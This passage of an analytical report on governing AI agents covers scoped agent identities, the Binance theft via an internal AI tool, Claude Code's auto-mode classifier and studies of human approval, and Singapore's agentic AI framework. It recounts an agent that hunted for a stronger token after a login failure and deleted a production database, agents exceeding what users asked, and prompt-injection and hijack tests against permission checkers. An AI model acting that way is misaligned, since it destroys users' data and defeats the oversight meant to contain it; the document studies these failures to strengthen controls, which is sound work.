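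An untested copy may also be incomplete or impossible to restore. The guide recommends a drill in which the customer restores a copy into an empty database, compares it with the original, and records how long the restore took and how old the copy was. PocketOS's copy was three months old. With a nightly export, it would have been at most about a day old, and the rental firms would have lost Friday's bookings instead of three months of them. A board can understand the restore time and the copy's age without knowing anything about databases, which makes them unusually good evidence for assurance.

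### Binance: other people using the company's AI tool

A backup cannot restore stolen cryptocurrency. The theft from Binance took place on 29 October 2026, and the exchange published an incident report five days later. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers had been gaining access to employees' computers since June. Binance detected the first intrusion, replaced the affected engineer's computer and reset their credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work the engineer did and with whom.

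On 20 October the attackers used an internal AI tool and a computer they already controlled to take over the systems of two more developers. They stole the money nine days later. By 3 November about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that the exchange's co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a second-hand report in Ukrainian, adds that Yi He thought excessive access rights for AI tools may have contributed to the theft, but that the final technical cause was still unknown in late November.

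Changpeng Zhao, the founder and largest shareholder, who no longer manages the company, blamed complacency. *El fundador de Binance reconoció que la “complacencia” de los líderes* (Tagliabue, 2026) reports him as saying that, after years without trouble, staff were relying on security procedures that they did not keep updating. Yi He's explanation is more useful than Zhao's because it points to decisions that the company can trace. Somebody approved the wider permissions, and Binance can find out who did, why, and whether anyone had set a date to withdraw them.

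In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, argues that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Segal says every other step was familiar, including the use of a permission that was too broad, and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has something to gain from interest in the case, but the argument doesn't depend on that product. The argument implies that Binance could have reduced the risk with controls that predate AI agents. The AI tool was one more thing inside the company with access worth stealing, and security teams that review only employees' accounts will miss it.

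A second organisational problem, according to Segal, is that an employee who suspects a job interview led to an intrusion has to admit to job-hunting to report it. Segal doesn't claim that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. Binance's response was reportedly more punitive. According to InternetUA, the company tested its staff with a simulated attack, gave the seven who failed serious warnings, and told them they could lose their jobs if they failed again. Failing a test is different from reporting a mistake, but the warnings may still discourage employees from calling the security team.

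Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance also rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers. It now plans to give employees only the information their jobs require, and has invited three outside security companies to audit it. The invitation is a good sign, but the audits will provide evidence only once they produce findings, and their value to customers will depend on how much Binance publishes.

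### How an agent gets an identity of its own

The token at PocketOS was a bearer token, which a service accepts from whoever presents it. Railway's API treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from an engineer or a script. At Amazon, Kiro also worked with an engineer's permissions.

An agent with its own identity has a separate entry in the system where the organisation keeps its staff accounts. No other program or person uses that entry. The entry names an accountable owner, an employee who decides what the agent needs, reviews its access and answers questions when something goes wrong. When the owner changes jobs, the organisation has to name a new one, or the agent will keep running with permissions that nobody reviews.

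The entry gives the agent no access by itself. At the start of a task, the agent proves its identity to an authorisation server and identifies the person it is working for. The server then issues a token that grants only the permissions found on all three of these lists: what the person may do, what the agent may do, and what the task requires. Suppose an engineer may change domains and delete volumes, the agent may change domains and read logs, and the task is to add a domain. Only changing domains is on all three lists, so the agent can change domains but can't delete volumes, even though the engineer can.

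The token also names the agent and the person who delegated the task to it. The hosting service checks the token with each command and copies both names into its log. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the record also names the second agent, which should receive no more access than the first. An investigator can then follow the chain of names back to a person, instead of seeing only the last program to act.

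Finally, the organisation can revoke the agent's identity without locking out the engineer. Revocation is not always immediate, because some services check a token's digital signature without contacting the server that issued it. Those services continue to accept a cancelled token until it expires, so short token lifetimes limit the delay.

Short lifetimes and narrow permissions for credentials protect against different failures. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token that expired after 15 minutes would hardly have helped, while a narrow permission would have prevented the deletion. Expiry matters more when someone steals a credential and uses it later. At Binance, the theft came nine days after the developers' systems were taken over. Short-lived credentials would have made it harder to keep access for that long, although an attacker who still controls a machine may be able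 to obtain new ones.

Railway offers something close to this through a connection designed for AI tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and the agent receives short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits what the agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

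A separate identity would not have protected PocketOS either if the old token had remained in its file. When the credentials for its task failed, the agent searched for others and found a more powerful set. An organisation that introduces agent identities also has to find and cancel the old tokens in its files, which is likely to take longer than introducing the identities.

### Standards still under construction

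Companies have used most of these methods for ordinary software for years, but they lack an agreed way of applying them to agents that choose their own steps and pass work to one another. In a February 2026 concept paper, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and keep reliable records of their actions. It also asked how to limit the harm from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. NIST proposed a project to demonstrate answers using existing identity standards and commercial products, and invited comments until early April.

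A concept paper comes at the beginning of such a project and sets no requirements, so a supplier that advertises an agent as compliant with it is claiming very little. In the same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research into their security and identity. Neither the paper nor the initiative is a standard, so for now a company deploying agents has to write its own rules on identity and explain them to its auditors.

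In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common security flaws in web software, published a list that companies can use sooner, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first three risks are attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. The others are compromised components from suppliers, unexpected execution of code, corrupted memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

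The PocketOS incident involved no attacker and fits under both tool misuse and abuse of privileges. That overlap is a reason to use the list for questions in a design review rather than to sort incidents into its ten categories. The list doesn't measure how often each kind of failure occurs, so a team still has to work out which could do the most damage in its own systems.

### A payroll agent and its ceiling

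Terminal 3, a digital identity company, describes a payroll agent whose authority is fixed before each run. Employment and payroll records determine whom the agent may pay, thresholds determine which payments need more scrutiny, and a ceiling limits the total. This is the company's own description of the design, and it doesn't show how well the design performs.

Suppose a firm applies such limits to a payroll of 40 employees who each earn $3,000 a month, or $120,000 in total. A person must review any payment more than 10% above the previous month's, and the whole run cannot exceed $125,000. If a forged email leads the agent to try to pay a forty-first employee, the payment software rejects the payment because that person isn't in the records. If the agent adds a zero to someone's salary, the software holds the payment for review. The agent cannot raise either limit during the run, whatever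 it reads. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent gained new authority halfway through its task by finding a token.

Now suppose the agent misreads an overtime rule and overpays people by 8%, or $240 each. Each payment is under the threshold. The agent can overpay 20 employees, by $4,800 in total, before another overpayment would take the total over the ceiling. It has used its own identity, paid real employees and stayed within its permissions. The log has the correct agent and owner, so the firm knows whom to ask about the error, but giving the agent its own identity did not prevent it.

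The ceiling limited the loss, and an organisation can set that limit in advance according to the risk of the task. But a ceiling on the total protects only against paying too much. If the agent can also edit employees' bank details, one mistake or prompt injection could send the whole $120,000 to the wrong accounts, even if every amount is correct and no threshold is crossed. The firm therefore has to keep the bank details where the payroll agent can read them but not change them, and have someone else confirm any change before the run begins.

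## Claude Code: how well people review an agent's requests

The payroll firm's threshold protects it only if somebody properly reads the payments the software holds for review. In 2026 Anthropic tested how carefully people read similar approval requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. Participants stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic published the figure in August, when it announced that software would take over most of these approvals.

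### From asking every time to automated review

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before every file write and every shell command, a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to wiping a disk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative on 24 March. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews proposed actions instead of the user. Actions it judges safe run immediately, and the software blocks those it judges risky. Auto mode began as a trial for teams, opened to all users on 10 July, and became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans on 14 August.

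Auto mode stayed opt-in at first on Enterprise plans and for customers who reach Claude through Anthropic's developer interface or a cloud provider. Anthropic explains in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this gave administrators time to review the change. It planned to make the same switch for these customers about a month later, so it had not concluded that company work was too risky for automated review. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) already described auto mode as the default by 28 September, and Anthropic's current documentation confirms that it is now the default on every plan. Organisations that use the settings for HIPAA, the US health data law, still start in manual mode, and any administrator can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

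A software update therefore changed the form of human oversight at companies that made no decision during those weeks. In IMDA's terms, their developers moved roughly from "agent and human collaborate" to "agent operates, human approves". The change may well have been right for those companies.

Many users already reviewed few of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Some of these rules covered any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. Auto mode added a check for these users, but it removed one for anyone who had been reading every command.

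### What the classifier checks

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because developers can undo edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. An organisation's rules also apply before the classifier does, and a rule that forbids an action blocks it in every mode. The classifier checks most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

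Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes the results because they may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. The classifier first runs a quick, deliberately strict check. If this flags an action, the classifier checks it again, reasoning before it decides.

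The classifier has to determine whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Dangerous actions include destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, and changing shared systems. Authorisation is harder to judge. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should not treat that as permission to delete the copies on the team's server. It should also block an agent that responds to a login error by searching files for other credentials. Much the same thing happened at PocketOS, where the agent was running in a different product.

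When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the person has to decide. According to Anthropic's documentation, if nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. Organisations can also write rules so that particular commands always need a person's approval.

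A user can lift many of the blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a project's shared history unless the user also names the branch. I think this is a better form of consent than a "yes" button, because users have to know what the target is to type its name.

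The classifier falls between a system-level control and an instruction. Software outside the agent enforces the block, but a model decides what to block, so the control sometimes fails in a way that a permission setting does not. A user's request to wait before deploying is weaker still, because the classifier rereads it from the conversation at each check, and the request can disappear when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

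Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. The classifier has since moved to a newer model, so these rates may have changed.

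### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In its announcement, Anthropic opens its case against manual review by noting that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those requests are probably safe, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve them without reading. That may be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 10, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. The rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, so an organisation that tracked only approval rates would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart.

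Real users reject about 300 of every 10,000 requests, which is 30 times the number of dangerous requests in this example. Most of those rejections must have another cause, such as an agent misunderstanding the task. All 10 dangerous requests could still be among the 9,700 that users approved. If the approval rate fell from 97% to 90%, a manager still couldn't tell from that whether users were catching more of the dangerous requests.

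IMDA's framework advises organisations to track approval rates and response times. Response times, like approval rates, are hard to interpret. A two-second answer may come from an expert who recognises a routine command or from someone who did not read it, and a long delay may only mean that the reviewer was away.

Changes over time are more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns are good reasons to look into how a team reviews requests, but they don't show how many dangerous requests got through, because nobody knows which requests were dangerous.

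An organisation can test reviewers by planting a request it knows a competent reviewer should reject and recording what happens. Mitchell and colleagues call these test cases canaries, and Anthropic's study used one for each participant.

### What the testers caught

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

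The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
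| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows little benefit from combining testers and the classifier. If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

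Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw a single planted command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If hasty testers got through more requests, their haste, rather than fatigue, would explain some of the drop. Fatigue is still a likely explanation, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings.

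Fatigue cannot explain most of the result, though. Even early in a session, testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands. Breaks and shorter shifts might bring a tired reviewer back to that rate, but it is still too low to rely on.

The test conditions could have raised or lowered the figure. Testers weren't risking their own code or customers, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system. But they knew they were being watched. They also saw dangerous commands far more often than most developers do, and people who almost never see one may be even slower to notice it.

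Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either side of this comparison. The 89% is incomplete without one, because a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%. The closest available figure is the 0.4% from the earlier test. At these rates, the classifier would block about nine of the 10 dangerous requests in the hypothetical 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would be mistakes, but each would cause little disruption if the agent found another route, whereas manual review would interrupt people 10,000 times.

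A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, about as severe as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users had chosen their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if auto mode is no safer.

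Other organisations could run a smaller version of the tester study on their own staff. About 100 planted requests would measure the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points, enough to tell a team that catches most of them from one that catches few. The requests have to be harmless if approved, as Anthropic's were. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. They suggest responding to missed requests with a break, a change of task or retraining. Staff would also accept the tests more easily if they were told in advance that tests will happen, though not when.

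### Plans, commands and interruptions

People examine some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic added plan approval because people were tuning out repeated requests. Claude sets out what it intends to do, and the user can edit or approve the whole plan before work begins.

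A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is in ordinary language, arrives once, and concerns what the user wants, which is what they know best. In Claude Code, the option to reject a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and invites the user to say what to change, so many rejections are probably ordinary revisions. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they detect danger 13 times as often in plans as in commands. Nobody has published a test of how well users spot dangers planted in plans.

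Plans also leave out whatever the agent improvises later. At PocketOS, a plan for the staging task would probably not have included deleting the production database, because the agent turned to deletion only after its login failed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research which found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving plans is a good use of a person's attention, but software still has to check the commands that follow.

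Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users relied on automatic approval more than newer users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Newer users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users in about 9%.

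Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, but in a different way. This is plausible, since someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt. But 32% of interruptions, the largest share, were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are clearly following the work, but that doesn't show they would notice a dangerous command, or notice it in time, given that the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

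The study has other limits, some of which Anthropic acknowledges. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was the default, so part of the shift to automatic approval may only reflect users discovering the setting. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

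Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent gradually removes the abilities that oversight requires. This is a stronger claim than that reviewers get tired. Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983, in which operators lose the practice they need to step in, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to people who supervise agents.

Developers who mostly approve a coding agent's work write less code themselves and gradually get worse at seeing what is wrong with it. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. The agent also produces more than anyone can follow, and its user is trying to finish a job while supervising it. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies can use people's approvals to train later models, a problem Bainbridge's operators did not face. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training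 may produce agents whose work is even easier to approve without thought.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, some for the companies that build agents and others for the employers that use them. Builders could ask reviewers to record their own view before seeing the agent's, ask a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval, and group related actions into one review. Employers could have staff regularly do the work without AI, rotate them between tasks, enforce breaks, stop rewarding sheer volume, and ensure that nobody approves an action they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems that make them think harder.

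The paper's argument about reviewers' attention is persuasive, but there is less evidence on loss of skill. Studies from 2026 mostly test other parts of the argument, such as whether people defer to agents and put less effort into review.

The clearest evidence on deference comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code to assess whether an advisory scheme for farms had worked, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The work involved four technical choices, each with two defensible answers. For each choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know that the agent's positions had been chosen at random.

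Participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Organisations will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they decided independently.

Both answers were defensible, so following the agent was not an error here. The problem is that a coin flip decided choices that the specialists believed they had made. In the trial, people also often gave up a side they had already taken when the agent favoured the other. This suggests that asking reviewers to record a view first may not work well, although a written commitment may hold better than a passing remark. The direct effect of the agent's lean on the final recommendation was smaller and statistically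 uncertain. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

Evidence from code review is less worrying. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened in projects without agents, which suggests that agents were not the cause. Effort on coding held steady, and testing improved slightly.

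Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that across 718 firms, the arrival of agents led to longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes sent back for revision. Reviewers were evidently not approving changes carelessly, and the extra work held back the firms' output.

These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* distinguishes reviewing the code an agent produces from approving the actions it takes along the way, whose effects may never appear in the code. Code review is a recognised part of a developer's job, with time set aside for it and colleagues who see the result. A permission request interrupts other work and disappears once someone answers it, so people probably give it less care than they give code review.

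Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people often reduce their oversight on purpose, checking more when the stakes seem high and less when they are short of time. One participant said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but an interview can't show whether they would now miss an error they once would have caught.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes an experiment that could test whether people lose skill at finding errors when they use an AI checking tool. Teams would receive the tool in random order, so some would have used it for longer than others. Researchers would measure everyone's expertise beforehand, then later take the tool away and count how many planted errors each team found. If teams with longer exposure did worse, and extra practice prevented the decline, lost skill would be the likely cause. Regular practice without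 AI is a sensible precaution until someone runs a study like this, though nobody has measured its benefit.

The amount of work is a more immediate problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical staff at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so reviewers have to choose what to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and concludes that a system that refers 500 actions a day to one person may be less safe than one that refers five, because routine requests use up the attention that the dangerous one needs. This result doesn't come from a study of real reviewers, but it fits what happened to Anthropic's testers after 50 requests.

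### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic ran the tester study, sells the product and benefits when people use it more. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It also chose the dangerous commands, and its announcement does not list them. A company that knows which commands its classifier blocks well could, even unintentionally, choose those commands.

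These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but probably not to doubt that the classifier catches more of the commands than people do. Even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. But the comparison is with people who approve requests as they ordinarily do, not with people who review each one carefully. Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who scrutinises every action, and the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

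Outside firms also tested auto mode, at Anthropic's invitation. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with hidden instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. This result mainly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the classifier, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off.

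Anthropic acknowledged in April that companies test their agents' resistance to such attacks by their own methods, and that nobody independently verifies the results. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) has a more useful design. It tests the permission checkers of Claude Code and two rival products on tasks where the permitted targets are known in advance, and it includes both authorised and unauthorised actions, so it can count false alarms as well as misses. According to its title, checking improves when the scope of authorisation is explicit, which fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier's most common mistake is about consent. Organisations can help by telling the agent exactly which systems a task covers.

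These results don't transfer directly to lending or hiring. A command that wipes a database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, and Anthropic can list the kinds of command to block. But an unfair loan refusal looks much like a fair one, and the unfairness may appear only across hundreds of decisions. A classifier that checks whether the user authorised the action would allow them all. Planted tests are also harder to write for these decisions, because experts first have to agree on the right answer.

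Human reviewers may do better in those fields because they see fewer cases and know the subject, but they may also do worse. The trial with the 50 analysts is a closer comparison than the tester study because it concerned judgement rather than obvious danger, and its results give no reason for confidence in the reviewers. Employers and lenders in the European Union can't simply replace reviewers with a classifier, because EU law requires human oversight of many such systems and expects overseers to be alert to automation bias.

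A classifier also can't be held accountable for its decisions. If a developer approves a deletion, the log records their name and someone can ask them why, but if the classifier allows it, nobody at the company approved that particular action. Less accountability is lost if the developer was approving nearly everything without reading it. It would also be unfair for a company to blame such a developer for command number 51, since few of the testers would have stopped it.

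Responsibility for an automated approval reasonably belongs to the people who decided how it would work. Somebody chose auto mode or accepted the default, listed the systems the agent may trust, and wrote the rules for what it may never do. A person can give these few decisions full attention, and the company can record who made them. Whoever made them should also see what the classifier blocked and a sample of what it allowed, and should accept in writing that some dangerous commands will get through, including about one in nine of the obvious ones on Anthropic's figures.

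## Singapore's framework: matching an agent's freedom to the risk

IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI offers the people who write an agent's rules a way to decide which actions it may take alone. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Teo's ministry, it was the first framework in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework is voluntary, but existing laws still cover what a company's agents do.

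The latest version of the framework is 1.5, which IMDA released on 20 May after comments from more than 60 companies and updated on 5 June. *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the main additions, including advice on agents that other companies supply, groups of agents working together, and reviewing changes. IMDA also added 14 case studies from companies and public bodies, and one of its own.

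An organisation can treat the framework's four parts as decisions to take in order: how to limit the risk, who is responsible for what, which controls to build and monitor, and how to prepare users. If monitoring turns up something unexpected, IMDA advises going back to the first decision.

### Limiting the risk before building anything

Part of the first decision is whether to use an agent at all, since fixed rules do some jobs better. IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is), and lists factors that affect each.

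| Affects | Factor | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Impact | Access to outside systems | Internal or isolated tools | Sending data to other companies' systems |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reading, with a few fixed tools | Writing, or operating a whole computer |
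| Impact | Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Likelihood | Complexity of the task | Listing action points from a meeting | Applying a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Likelihood | Exposure to outside systems | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Likelihood | Who provides or runs the agent | The organisation itself | A supplier that discloses little |
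| Likelihood | Complexity of the system | One agent working in sequence | Several agents handing work to each other |

Outside systems appear under both headings. They can make a failure worse, because an agent with access to them can leak data or overload them with requests, and more likely, because they can feed the agent hidden instructions.

IMDA gives no weights and no cut-off score, so two companies could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions. Some of this variation is sensible, because a hospital and a marketing agency can tolerate different errors. But without a cut-off, no company can "pass" the assessment, and outsiders can learn little from a company's claim to have followed it unless the company also publishes its reasoning.

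For security risks, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. For example, a supplier's invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, and the agent's output reaches the payment software. Anyone who can send an invoice can therefore feed text to an agent that has access to money. The map shows where software should check the data.

Once an organisation has chosen a task, IMDA advises it to limit the agent's tools and data, its freedom to choose its own procedure, and the damage it could do before someone takes it offline. IMDA recommends setting these limits through system-level controls wherever possible, rather than through instructions to the model. It notes that instructions are easier for a model to bypass and tend to vary between users, whereas an organisation can define a software limit once and enforce it for everybody.

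The same approach can improve accuracy. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires and found that it sometimes relied on expired documents. To make the agent use only current documents, the team recorded their versions, expiry dates and relationships to one another, rather than telling the agent to check dates.

IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in fixed rules. Harmful content takes too many forms to list, so a second model may detect it better than rules would. Claude Code similarly uses a classifier to assess whether a user has authorised a command. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or a human review to catch what it misses.

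### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos's agent reads all of the company's internal IT requests, or tickets. Each type of ticket is assigned to one of three tiers based on its scores for severity, reversibility and feasibility of review. The company's percentages would divide 1,000 tickets as follows.

| Tier | Examples | Who does what | Tickets per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Password resets, access requests, status questions | The agent proposes, and the employee who asked confirms | 600 |
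| 2 | Changes to accounting codes, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses and proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it | 300 |
| 3 | Production releases, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work without the agent | 100 |

Engineers approve at least 300 fixes and handle another 100 tickets themselves, so the other 600 never reach them. If each approval takes ten minutes (an invented figure), 300 approvals take 50 hours. If engineers had to approve all 900 tickets the agent handles, they would need 150 hours and would spend two-thirds of that time on requests such as password resets.

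The remaining approvals are also of a better kind. An engineer at Dayos sees a written diagnosis and a proposed fix. These are more like the plans that Claude Code's users often send back than the single commands they nearly always approve. But Dayos hasn't published how many wrong diagnoses its engineers catch.

For the 600 tickets in the first tier, the main safeguard is a biweekly audit, in which a reviewer reads a cross-section of the agent's records. Dayos doesn't give the sample size. If the agent mishandled six of the 600 tickets and the reviewer read 30, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would be about 27%. If the agent mishandled 60, the chance would be about 96%. An audit of this size would quickly expose a common fault but usually miss a rare one, so it suits only work where rare faults do little harm.

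Dayos says every action in this tier is reversible, but the consequences of a password reset may not be. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again but cannot take back what the impostor read in between. The confirmation step doesn't help, because the person who confirms is the one who made the request. That person can check whether the agent understood the request, but should not be the one to judge whether they are entitled to the access. Dayos also puts "access requests" in the first tier and "permission modifications" in the third without explaining the difference, though a request for access is often a request to change permissions.

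Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Neither figure measures safety, and Dayos sells the platform it built the agent on. A count of wrong fixes and reopened tickets in each tier would be far more useful.

### The same questions for an agent that pays suppliers

Dayos hasn't published how it combined its three scores. Adding them up would be a mistake, because severity and reversibility determine how much review a job needs, while feasibility determines whether anyone can provide it. If a job could cause severe, irreversible harm and nobody can review the agent's work, the job should stay with people. A company that wants an agent to handle 1,000 supplier invoices a month would therefore set its tiers by severity and reversibility, then check whether people can realistically do the reviews those tiers require.

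| Job | Severity | Reversibility | Can a person review it? | Tier | Jobs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order and delivery record | Low | Full, until payment | Yes, but slowly | 1 | 1,000 |
| Pay a matched invoice from a known supplier | Moderate | Partial, if the supplier returns the money | Yes, one at a time | 2 | 960 |
| Pay a new supplier, or one whose bank details have changed | High | Very little | Yes, with a phone call | 3 | 40 |

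This plan requires 960 approvals a month, more than three times as many as Dayos needs for 1,000 tickets, because most of the jobs end with money leaving the company. At two minutes each, the approvals take 32 hours. Nearly all of them are routine, so the reviewer is likely to stop reading closely, as many of Anthropic's testers evidently did.

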